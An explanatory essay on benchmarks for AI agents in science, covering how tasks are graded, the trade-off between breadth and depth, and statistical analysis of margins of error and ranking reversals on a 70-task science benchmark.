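# Domain-specific and broad benchmarks for AI agents in science: coverage, depth and cost

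## What benchmarks for scientific agents measure, and what coverage means

A benchmark for AI agents in science is a fixed set of research problems with a fixed method for grading the answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems, and scientists use them to judge which system could help with their own work. A broad benchmark takes its problems from many fields, such as astronomy and ecology, while a domain-specific benchmark takes them all from one. Good problems are hard to make, so benchmark builders usually have to choose between covering many fields and including many problems in each.

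### Agents, tasks and trials

An agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, called the harness. The harness passes the model's requests to tools, runs the code the model writes and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (Ren, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a survey of scientific agents, describes this process as a loop. A planner, usually the language model itself, breaks the problem into steps and draws on a memory of earlier results. The agent carries out each step with tools such as a search engine, a simulator or a laboratory instrument. A verifier checks the results, and the planner makes a new plan if something is wrong.

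Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the thing under test as the model and the harness together, so a model's benchmark score means little unless the harness is known. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in two harnesses on 98 problems from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 22.12 out of 100 in the Claude Code harness and 37.59 in Codex. GLM-5.3-Flash did better in Claude Code, averaging 46.97 compared with 32.85 in Codex.

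A task is one problem in a benchmark, with its data, instructions and a way of grading the result. Terminal-Bench, for example, is a family of tests for agents that work at a command line. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the four parts of a task in the Terminal-Bench format: a written instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a set of tests, and a reference solution that shows one valid approach.

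A trial is one run of one agent on one task. A language model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may pass a task in one trial and fail it in the next. Many evaluators therefore run several trials of each task. Terminal-Bench, for example, uses three for each of the 70 tasks in its science edition. The reported score depends on how evaluators combine the trials. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of its trials will pass three in a row about 42% of the time. The same agent will pass at least one of three trials about 98% of the time.

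### How graders score a scientific task

One way to grade an agent is to run a program that checks the files it produces. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses such programs for 102 tasks. In one task, the agent trains a model to predict whether a drug is toxic, and passes if the model scores at least 0.77 on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In another, the agent uses motion-sensor data to work out when a person fell asleep and woke up, and the program compares those times with known answers. In a third, the agent maps gaps in Toronto's fire-station coverage. This task has no single right answer, so a language model compares the agent's map with a reference map, and the agent needs 60 points to pass.

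Grading by program is fast and repeatable, but it can fail good work over trivial differences. Anthropic reports a case from an audit of another benchmark in which a capable agent could fail because the instructions did not specify where to save a script and the tests checked only one location.

A second method is to compare the agent's answer with a published value. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) masks the key results in 20 astrophysics papers and sets 111 tasks in which an agent has to recover them. An easy task is to count the stars in a catalogue from the Gaia space telescope that meet four conditions (the answer is 864,268). One of the hardest, rated at several weeks of an expert's time, is to rebuild a method for computing gravitational forces and report its typical error. Two correct analyses can differ slightly, so each number has a tolerance, and the agent earns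 credit for a task only if every number falls within its tolerance.

Graders can also use a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a weight for each. *PaperBenchX* (2026), from UniPat AI, has 93 tasks in which agents reproduce experiments from published papers, and a typical task has 38 criteria. Evaluators first rerun the agent's submission from scratch and count only the evidence that the rerun produces. If criterion i has weight wᵢ and the grader awards it sᵢ, a number between 0 and 1, the task score is

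R = Σ wᵢsᵢ, where the weights add up to 1.

UniPat AI reports this as a partial score, which is the average of R over all tasks, and a full rate, which is the share of tasks on which R is above 0.9. The partial score makes the same runs look much better. Across ten agents it ranged from 27.53% to 59.08%, while the best full rate was 14%, or 13 of 93 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues consider exact matching suitable for grading information retrieval, scripts for well-structured computation, and rubrics for open-ended analysis that a scientist could do in several valid ways. But language models usually apply the rubrics, and their verdicts vary and need to be compared regularly with those of human experts.

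### The benchmark as a sample

Most benchmark tasks have known answers, so people use them mainly to learn how an agent would do on the much larger body of work the tasks represent. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes the items in a benchmark as "effectively a sample from a much larger conceptual set". *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats this idea statistically, assuming that the questions are drawn at random from an unseen and infinite "super-population" of possible questions. The average score on a benchmark's questions is then an estimate of the average over the whole population, and the estimate improves as the number of questions grows.

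*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but there are too few of them to show that it would be better on other similar questions. A statement such as "this agent is good at ecology" is about generalized accuracy.

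Treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample is an idealization, because benchmark builders seldom choose tasks at random. Bean and colleagues found that 17.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any random sampling, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Only 16.0% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

Developers of benchmarks for scientific agents tend to select tasks strictly. Zhang and colleagues kept 98 of 647 candidate tasks after checking them for validity, realism and completeness. Ye and colleagues used only papers that had an author willing to help and whose core results need less than six hours on an ordinary workstation with one graphics processor. These rules are sensible, but they narrow the range of scientific work that the score covers. For example, the tasks include little of the work of an astrophysicist who spends most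 of the year running large simulations.

Benchmark scores are meaningful only to the extent that the tasks represent the intended domain. This is an old problem in educational testing, and Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) apply the lesson to AI in *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*. Drawing more tasks from a skewed pool gives a better estimate of performance on that pool, but it does not make the tasks more representative of the domain.

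### Coverage, depth and precision

People want a benchmark's score to describe some body of work, and coverage is the share of that work that appears in the tasks. Depth is how much of one field's range the tasks reach, including its skills, tools, kinds of data and project lengths. Precision is how little the score would change if the builders had drawn different tasks of the same kind. Bean and colleagues use the older term "content validity" for whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of what is being measured, which includes both coverage and depth.

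A hypothetical example shows how the three can differ. A university with twenty science departments wants to know how well an agent would serve all of them, so it looks at three benchmarks.

Benchmark A has twenty tasks, one short data exercise from each department, so its coverage of fields is complete. It has almost no depth, since one exercise tests very little of a field. Its score is also imprecise, because each task is worth 5 points out of 100 and a different twenty exercises could easily produce a different score.

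Benchmark B has six tasks, all from ecology. The agent designs a field survey, maps a species from satellite images, identifies organisms from DNA in pond water, simulates a food web, pools the results of forty older studies, and redoes an analysis that takes a specialist a month. The benchmark is deep for its size, but it leaves out the other nineteen departments, and a score averaged over six tasks is unreliable.

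In all 2,000 tasks of Benchmark C, the agent fits the same growth curve to a table of animal counts. The benchmark's precision is high, because another 2,000 tables would give nearly the same score, but it has hardly any coverage or depth.

Coverage also depends on the claim. If only the ecologists want to use the agent, benchmark B covers a good part of what matters, even though its tasks haven't changed, while benchmark C still covers very little.

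A task labeled with a field's name is weak evidence that a benchmark covers that field. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which maps the tasks in agent benchmarks to kinds of work, counts a task as relevant if it belongs to a field of work, and as representative only if it has the realistic scope, context and complexity of that work. Of the tasks in the study, 27.0% required a single skill and 32.6% required four or more, and a task of either kind could be labeled "chemistry".

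### The task budget

If a benchmark has N tasks and its builders spread them evenly over K fields, each field gets N/K tasks. For a benchmark of 100 tasks this gives:

| Fields (K) | Tasks per field (N/K) | Weight of one task in the field's score | Total tasks needed for 100 per field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 point | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 points | 500 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 points | 2,000 |

An agent's field score is its result on a broad benchmark's tasks in one field. With five tasks, one trial each and pass-or-fail grading, the score can take only six values: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. More trials per task would allow values in between, but the agent would still face the same five problems. Having so few tasks also limits depth. If a field has ten distinct kinds of work and each task tests one, five tasks miss at least half of them.

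Benchmarks rarely divide their tasks evenly among fields. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) has 116 tasks in four disciplines, an average of 29 each, but chemistry has 42 and medicine has 12. The number of tasks per field also depends on how finely one divides science. The same 116 tasks fall into 32 subfields, an average of fewer than four each. *PaperBenchX* averages about eight tasks for each of its 12 research areas, or between 15 and 16 for each of the six broader domains that contain them.

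### A short history

The first broad tests of scientific knowledge in language models were sets of exam questions. MMLU (2020) is a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects, an average of 236 per subject. GPQA (2023) and Humanity's Last Exam (2025) have much harder questions. All three test static knowledge, as Ye and colleagues point out, and none requires the long series of practical steps that makes up a research project.

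Tests of agents at work started to become common in 2023 and 2024. MLAgentBench had 13 tasks, all in machine learning. SciCode had 80 problems in five subjects, DiscoveryBench had 239 in six, and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues had 102 in four. The best agent in Chen and colleagues' main comparison solved 32.4% of the tasks with three attempts at each, a score that is now useful mainly as a sign of the benchmark's age.

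Domain-specific benchmarks developed alongside broad ones. They include LAB-Bench and BixBench in biology, PaperBench in machine learning, and the 2025 astrophysics replications. Most agent benchmarks stayed near a hundred tasks, but *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) combined eleven smaller benchmarks into a set of more than 2,400 problems. Tasks also became longer, with time limits in *PaperBenchX* ranging from 4 to 72 hours.

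The number of tasks per field fell from 236 in the MMLU data to about 25 in the 2024 benchmark of Chen and colleagues and about eight in *PaperBenchX*. The comparison is rough, since a task that takes hours can reveal more about an agent than a multiple-choice question. Researchers also still write large question sets. Schroeder and colleagues, for example, wrote 1,078 questions for 12 areas of middle-school science, or about 90 per area.

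### The argument for both kinds of benchmark

The case for having both broad and domain-specific benchmarks consists of four premises and a conclusion:

1. A few tasks measure an agent's ability in a field imprecisely.
2. A few tasks omit much of the field's work.
3. Results in other fields do not fill the gap.
4. More tasks per field are expensive.
5. So both kinds of benchmark are needed.

Imprecision and omission in a benchmark need different remedies. Adding more tasks of the same kind, as with the 2,000 growth curves, makes the results more precise but doesn't cover the work the benchmark leaves out.

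The premise about other fields depends on the size of the field deviation, which is how much better or worse an agent truly is in one field than its overall ability and the field's difficulty would suggest. If field deviations are small, an agent's results in chemistry and physics predict its results in ecology fairly well, and five ecology tasks may be enough as a check, but if they are large, measuring its ability in ecology requires more ecology tasks.

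Benchmark builders have to choose between covering many fields and testing each in depth because tasks are expensive to make. With enough money and expert time, someone could build a broad benchmark with hundreds of varied tasks in every field, and it would replace twenty domain-specific ones. The acceptable cost depends on who is paying and what they plan to do with the result.

The four premises explain why a broad benchmark with a few tasks per field is not enough, but they do not by themselves explain why anyone needs a broad benchmark. An astronomer choosing an agent for astronomy might reasonably ignore one. The usual reply is that if results do not carry over well between fields (the third premise), a deep benchmark in astronomy is a poor guide to ecology, and anyone who wants to know how well agents do across science has to test them in many fields.

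## How precisely a few tasks measure ability in a field

Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 is a good test of the first premise, that a few tasks measure an agent's ability in a field imprecisely. It has 70 tasks across 20 fields, and enough of its results are public for anyone to check the margins of error by hand.

### A benchmark of 70 tasks in 20 fields

A team led by researchers at Stanford University released the benchmark in August 2026 as the science edition of Terminal-Bench. Working scientists contributed tasks from their own research, and reviewers kept those that were hard for the newest agents. The tasks fall into five groups.

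| Group | Tasks | Fields and number of tasks in each |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 19 | Biology 8, medicine and health 6, neuroscience 4, ecology and evolution 1 |
| Physical sciences | 17 | Astronomy and cosmology 6, physics 5, materials science 4, chemistry 2 |
| Earth sciences | 8 | Geoscience 5, atmosphere and climate 1, ocean and marine science 1, environment and sustainability 1 |
| Mathematical sciences | 17 | Applied mathematics and scientific computing 6, operations research and optimization 5, formal mathematics and theorem proving 3, statistics 3 |
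| Engineering sciences | 9 | Mechanical and aerospace 5, electrical and computer 2, chemical and process 1, civil and structural 1 |

The average is 3.5 tasks per field. Biology has the most, with eight, while chemistry has two and six fields, including ecology and evolution, have only one each.

The problems are substantial. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*, a leaderboard page from one of the benchmark's sponsors, describes several of them. In a geoscience task, the agent uses satellite images from one melt season to classify 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet by how they drained. In formal mathematics, it writes a computer-checkable proof of a case of a recent inequality. In mechanical engineering, it combines a simulation with inspection data to locate a real crack.

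The tests check the files, proofs or code that the agent produces. Each agent attempts every task three times, for a total of 210 trials, and its score is the percentage of trials it passes.

### Scores from August to November 2026

Nine agents were tested at launch. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, scored highest at 30.0%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex at 22.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna scored lowest at 3.3%. According to Terminal-Bench, every model also tested on its general benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3.0, scored more than ten points lower on the science edition.

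The best score rose from 30% to 75% in about three months. By October, Snorkel AI listed 17 agents, including GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 at 63.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 40.0%. On November 9, Anthropic released two more models, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2 at 74.6%, Mythos 5.2 at 75.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 64.8%.

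Developers now use the benchmark to advertise their models. In September, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed it first among its headline tests. Readers of such announcements need to know how large a difference in scores must be to be meaningful.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose that an agent passes any given trial with probability p, and that each trial is independent of the others. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average result is p. The variance, which is the average squared distance from that average, is

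p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score falls within one standard error of the true value about two thirds of the time, and within 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time. The standard error is largest when p is 50%, and halving it takes four times as many results.

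GPT-6 Astra passed 143 of its 210 trials, which Snorkel AI reports as 68.1% ±3.2. On the eight Earth-science tasks, it passed 19 of 24 trials, reported as 79.2% ±8.3. The formula gives the same margins for both results. Snorkel AI's page has no definition of the margins, but they are evidently single standard errors, calculated as if every trial were independent. A 95% interval is about twice as wide, so ±3.2 becomes ±6.3.

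The page's five group tables have no titles either, but the trial counts identify most of them. A score of 59.6% ±6.5 fits 34 passes in 57 trials, or 19 tasks at three trials each, and only the life sciences have 19 tasks. In the same way, 24 trials identify the Earth sciences table and 27 the engineering table. The other two tables have 51 trials each, because the physical and mathematical groups both have 17 tasks. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 33.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 31.4% in mathematics, and both figures appear in the last table, so that is the mathematical one. GPT-6 Astra's passes in the five tables add up to 143, as they should.

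### Three trials of one task are less than three tasks

The formula assumes 210 independent results, but the benchmark has only 70 tasks, each tried three times. If an agent lacks a technique that a task requires, it will probably fail all three trials, and the last two failures will add little information. Statisticians call such a set of related results a cluster. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how strongly results within a cluster agree. It is 0 when trials of the same task agree no more often than trials of different tasks, and 1 when trials of the same task always agree.

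For m tasks with k trials each, the standard error becomes

SE = √( p(1 − p)/m × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k ).

Applied to GPT-6 Astra's scores, with three trials per task, the formula gives these standard errors in percentage points:

| Tasks | Score | ρ = 0 (as printed) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 68.1% | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Life sciences, 19 | 59.6% | 6.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
| Physical sciences, 17 | 58.8% | 6.9 | 9.7 | 11.9 |
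| Earth sciences, 8 | 79.2% | 8.3 | 11.7 | 14.4 |
| Engineering, 9 | 70.4% | 8.8 | 12.4 | 15.2 |
| Mathematics, 17 | 80.4% | 5.6 | 7.9 | 9.6 |

The right margin also depends on the question. If the question is how the agent would score on the same 70 tasks again, the tasks are fixed, and the only source of error is the agent's inconsistency from run to run. The standard error is then √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/(mk)), which is about 2.3 points for GPT-6 Astra if ρ is 0.5. If ρ were 1, the margin would be zero, because every rerun would give the same score.

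A scientist usually wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, which NIST calls generalized accuracy. The choice of tasks then adds to the error, and the standard error at ρ = 0.5 is 4.5 points. The printed 3.2 therefore understates the uncertainty about other tasks of the same kind, although it overstates the uncertainty about these 70 tasks.

Other published margins suggest that 0.5 is a reasonable guess for ρ. Version 2.1 of the general Terminal-Bench test has 89 tasks, and agents get five trials of each. Its leaderboard shows the top agent at 83.8% ±1.2. The simple formula, which assumes independent trials, would give a margin of 1.7. The published margin is narrower, probably because the leaderboard's calculation treats the tasks as fixed. If so, the margins of the top six agents imply that ρ is between about 0.4 and 0.6.

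R&D World reports that in September Anthropic gave standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points for four models' scores on the science test. If the 210 trials were independent, the standard errors would be 2.9 to 3.4 points. The larger reported errors are also what one would expect if trials of the same task tend to have similar results.

Running more trials is therefore a poor substitute for adding tasks. At ρ = 0.5, running unlimited trials on the same 70 tasks would reduce GPT-6 Astra's standard error only from 4.5 to 3.9 points. Doubling the tasks to 140, with three trials each, would reduce it to 3.2.

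### Different scores on the same tasks

Sampling error does not explain every difference between published scores. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 40.0% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard but 52.6% in Anthropic's table. Combining the leaderboard's margin of 3.4 points with the widest of Anthropic's, 4.5, gives a standard error of about 5.6 points for the difference. The 12.6-point gap is more than twice that. Since both scores come from the same 70 tasks, the choice of tasks cannot account for any of the gap.

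Safeguards may account for part of the gap. Fable models decline some requests that touch on biology or cybersecurity, and Anthropic's own applications then pass the request to another model. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), by the testing company Vals AI, reports that the model scores 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallbacks and 79.03% if every task that needed one counts as a failure.

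Refusals in the life sciences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Fable 5.1 passed 22 of its 57 life-science trials on the public leaderboard. It would have needed about 48 passes, or 85%, to raise its overall score to 52.6% through that group alone, and the best agent in that group passed only 60%. Refusals in other groups, harness settings or the handling of crashes could also have contributed.

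Even the amount of computing power can affect a score. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six limits on memory and processing. Failures of the test environment fell from 5.8% under the strictest limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the model's success rate tended to rise as the limits loosened. But the changes in success rate between the strictest setting and three times that allowance were within the noise.

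A standard error reflects none of this. When different testers evaluate two agents, a gap of several points may reflect the test conditions as much as the agents. Anthropic's tables mix scores from different testers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that scores for other developers' models generally come from those developers or from public leaderboards.

### Intervals for very small samples

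The simple formula is also unreliable when the sample is small or the score is close to 0% or 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed all 51 of its trials in mathematics. Putting p = 0 into the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the agent were certain to fail every mathematical task. Snorkel AI reports the 0% without a margin of error.

GPT-6 Astra's 79.2% in the Earth sciences has the opposite problem, because the usual 95% interval at ρ = 0.5 runs from 56% to 102%, and a pass rate can't exceed 100%.

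Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against this kind of interval in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. With few results, the curve is a poor approximation and the intervals are usually too narrow. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of possible success rates and update it with the results. It also finds that some older methods, including the Wilson interval, work well.

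The Wilson interval contains every true success rate that is compatible with the observed score. It calculates the standard error separately for each possible rate, so it never collapses to zero or goes beyond 100%. For an observed share p in n independent results, its ends are

( p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With one trial per task, some typical results look like this:

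| Passes | A group of this size in Terminal-Bench-Science | Observed score | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | Ecology and evolution | 100% | 21% to 100% |
| 2 of 2 | Chemistry | 100% | 34% to 100% |
| 4 of 5 | Physics | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 6 of 8 | Biology | 75% | 41% to 93% |
| 48 of 70 | The whole benchmark | 69% | 57% to 78% |

The Bayesian method gives similar intervals. If every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible beforehand, passing four of five tasks gives an interval from 36% to 96%.

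With k trials per task, one can replace n with an effective sample size, the number of trials divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. At ρ = 0.5, GPT-6 Astra's 24 Earth-science trials are equivalent to about 12 independent ones, and the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 93%. For Gemini 3.8 Flash in mathematics, the interval's upper end is 7% if all 51 trials are independent and 18% if they are equivalent to only 17. These intervals are approximate, but they are much better than a margin of zero.

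Short tests are especially weak at showing that an agent is reliable. Suppose a laboratory requires an agent to succeed at least 95% of the time. If an agent passes all eight biology tasks, the Wilson interval for its success rate still extends down to 68%. The laboratory would need to see about 59 consecutive passes to rule out a rate below 95% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a true rate of 95% would have about a 5% chance of passing that many in a row.

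### Reversals between groups

Comparing the group tables with the overall ranking reveals many apparent specialists. Claude Opus 5.5 comes second overall but beats GPT-6 Astra in the physical sciences. Claude Opus 5 trails Fable 5.1 by ten points overall but leads it by eight in the Earth sciences. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 beat Opus 5 in mathematics, although Opus 5 is ahead of them overall.

Most of these reversals depend on only a few trials. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra in the physical sciences by 31 passes to 30, and Opus 5 leads Fable 5.1 in the Earth sciences by 11 to nine. The mathematics reversal is a little larger, with 17 passes for Fable 5, 16 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 13 for Opus 5 in 51 trials each. If Fable 5 and Opus 5 were equally good and all the trials were independent, a gap this large would still be common.

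At launch, Terminal-Bench noted that Grok 4.6 tied GPT-5.6 Sol for second place in engineering, the only group where Anthropic and OpenAI models did not take the top two places. The two agents had each passed four of 27 trials, and Fable 5, just behind them, had passed three.

The most lopsided reversal on the October leaderboard is in mathematics. GPT-5.6 Terra passed five of 51 trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash passed none, although Gemini 3.8 Flash has the higher overall score, 12.4% to 8.6%. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, shows that two equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. No other reversal on the leaderboard comes as close to the usual 5% threshold, and the calculation treats every trial as independent, which favors finding a difference.

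It also doesn't account for the number of comparisons. Seventeen agents form 136 pairs, and comparing each pair in all five groups makes 680 comparisons. If all the agents were equally good, a 5% threshold would flag up to about 34 of them by chance.

Gemini 3.8 Flash may still have a real weakness in mathematics. It passed 12 of 51 trials in the physical sciences and none of 51 in mathematics. Harder tasks are an unlikely explanation, because the two best agents did much better in mathematics than in the physical sciences. If the trials were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 4,000 times. But if the 12 passes came from four tasks passed three times each, the comparison would be four of 17 tasks against none of 17, a split that would occur by chance about one time in ten. The agent also ran in mini-SWE-agent, a different harness from the leaders', so the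 weakness might come from the harness rather than the model.

Some agents could still be stronger in certain fields than in others, and the benchmark may be too small to reveal it. The group tables can neither confirm nor rule out such specialists.

### How many tasks a ten-point difference requires

Benchmark builders can calculate in advance how many tasks they need. They first choose the smallest difference worth detecting, the acceptable risk of a false alarm, and the power, which is the chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power.

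For two agents with true success rates around 50% and one trial per task, the number of tasks for each agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²,

where d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For success rates of 45% and 55%, p(1 − p) is 0.2475 and d is 0.10, so each agent needs about 390 tasks.

That figure assumes the two agents take separate samples of tasks. Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If r is the correlation between the two agents' results, the required number of tasks is multiplied by 1 − r. At r = 0.5, the agents need about 195 shared tasks. Miller, who recommends paired comparisons in a paper on error bars, found correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular question sets.

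Running three trials per task also reduces the number of tasks needed. With ρ = 0.5, it falls by a third, to about 260 separate tasks or 130 shared ones, assuming that the agents' average scores on each task still correlate at 0.5. A benchmark that could detect ten-point differences in each of 20 fields would then need about 2,600 shared tasks, while Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks in total.

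Turning the calculation around gives the smallest true difference that a group of tasks can detect with 80% power. These figures again assume three trials per task, ρ = 0.5 and success rates near 50%:

| Number of tasks | Agents' task scores correlate at 0.5 | Agents' task scores do not correlate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 (whole benchmark) | 14 points | 19 points |
| 17 (mathematics) | 28 points | 39 points |
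| 8 (biology) | 40 points | 57 points |

Even the overall ranking is therefore less certain than it looks. GPT-6 Astra's 4.8-point lead over Opus 5.5 is about one standard error if their scores correlate at 0.5, which is the more favourable assumption. Opus 5's winning margin at launch, 7.6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol, is about 1.8 standard errors.

*Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* reanalyzed individual trials from the older Terminal-Bench 2.0 and reached a similar result. It used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing results to see how much the scores change. Each sample drew whole tasks with all their trials, so the confidence intervals accounted for the clustering of trials within tasks. After correction for the many pairs compared, the top two agents were statistically tied.

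Partial credit can reduce the number of tasks needed. Pass-or-fail results near 50% have a standard deviation of 50 points, the maximum possible. If rubric scores on the same tasks had a standard deviation of 30 points, the number of separate tasks needed would fall from 390 to about 140. But this reduction disappears if partial credit also brings the two agents' scores closer together. A rubric may also measure something different from whether the agent finished the job.

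Terminal-Bench plans regular releases with more tasks and broader coverage. The deadline for contributions to version 0.2 is October 5, 2026. The releases will also drop tasks that agents have mastered, so the total number of tasks may grow more slowly than the number of contributions.

### Large differences are easier to see

A few tasks can be enough to tell a good agent from a bad one. On the eight Earth science tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 79.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.8%. The gap of 58 points is between 3.5 and 5 standard errors at ρ = 0.5, depending on how closely the two agents' results correlate.

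The objection is correct for gaps of that size. But GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by 33 points on the same tasks, which is 1.8 to 2.5 standard errors and already leaves the result in doubt.

When each agent has one result per task, Fisher's exact test shows how large the gap between two agents must be to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With eight tasks, one agent has to pass at least five more than the other, a difference of 63 points. With five tasks it has to pass at least four more, or 80 points, and with four tasks it has to pass all of them while the other passes none. No result is significant with three tasks or fewer, which is all that ten of the 20 fields in Terminal-Bench-Science have. The test is somewhat cautious when both agents take the same tasks, but it gives a fair idea of the size of gap needed.

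Gaps this large do occur between generations of models. The overall score rose by 46 points from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. A small sample of tasks from one field can therefore show that agents have improved in biology since last year, or that a cheap model is far behind an expensive one.

A scientist choosing an agent usually compares the best ones available, and their scores are much closer. In November, the top three were Fable 5.2 at 74.6%, GPT-6 Astra at 68.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 64.8%, a spread of less than ten points. If their abilities in biology differ by a similar amount, eight biology tasks are very unlikely to show which agent is better.

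## What depth within a field consists of

The second premise is that a small set of tasks omits much of a field's work, in addition to giving imprecise results. Testing this premise requires knowing what a deep benchmark should contain, and people call benchmarks deep for at least four different reasons.

### Four meanings of depth

Depth can mean a benchmark's range, the variety of subfields and skills its tasks cover. A biology benchmark with a wide range includes tasks on designing experiments, judging clinical evidence and analyzing gene sequences.

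Depth can also mean that the tasks require a field's own tools and data. Astronomers keep catalogs in file formats that few other people use, and particle physicists run chains of simulation programs. An agent may understand the science and still fail because it cannot install the software or read the files.

Length is the amount of work in a single task. Reading a value off a graph takes a minute, while reproducing a published study from its raw data can take an expert weeks.

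Difficulty is how likely a competent agent is to get a task wrong. Benchmark builders sometimes measure it by how long the task takes. Ye and colleagues rated the difficulty of their 111 astrophysics tasks from 1 to 9 by estimating how long an expert would need, from a few minutes to several weeks. Longer tasks are often more difficult, but not always. Converting a thousand files to a new format is easy but takes a long time, while noticing that two samples have swapped labels may take ten minutes and still be too hard for most people.

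A benchmark can be deep in one of these ways and shallow in another. OpenAI designed GeneBench-Pro to be difficult. According to *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), GeneBench-Pro has 129 problems in genomics and medicine, which come with little guidance and with simulated data that may contain errors. To reach the right number, an agent has to make between 3 and 13 statistical decisions, each depending on the ones before. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* reports a pass rate of 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 32.3% for the same model and 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The problems are hard, but nearly all of them test one skill, statistical judgment about biological data.

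### Whether the tasks represent the work

Content validity is how well a test's items match everything the test is meant to measure. A test can fall short by including items that don't belong or by leaving out parts of the subject. Omissions are harder to notice because a reader sees only the items that are there.

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a search tool for finding such gaps. A user describes a use case, such as writing a function in the programming language Go. A language model writes three sample test questions for it, and the tool searches for similar items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. The model then removes clearly off-topic results.

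To test the tool, Diddee and colleagues took 20 broad skills and created six variants of each. They measured what share of the search results was fully relevant to each variant. For writing a function, the share was 86.7% for Python, 74.1% for C++, 28.6% for Java and 10.0% for Go. The shares for story writing varied less, from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction.

These shares probably understate the imbalance because they come from a short list of results, which would be equally full whether the suites held twenty good Python items or ten thousand. Small differences mean little, since a language model judged relevance and even human annotators often disagreed about it. But the gap between Python and Go is large, and a simple keyword search showed the same pattern.

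A gap in coverage matters most when agents are better at some parts of a skill than at others. For example, Diddee and colleagues found that some models that ranked at the top on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism ranked near the bottom when they had to complete passages of text on the subject.

The suites in that study were general, not tests of scientific agents, but a benchmark labeled "biology" could easily have the same problem, with many tasks on gene activity and almost none on proteins.

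### A wide range of short tasks

LifeSciBench, which OpenAI and Tacit Labs built, is deep mainly in range. Its 750 tasks come from 173 scientists, all with a doctorate and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, began by asking practicing scientists what kinds of work they do most often. They grouped the answers into seven workflows:

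- handling evidence
- analysis
- design and optimization
- scientific reasoning
- validation and operations
- translation, which means connecting laboratory results to patients
- scientific communication

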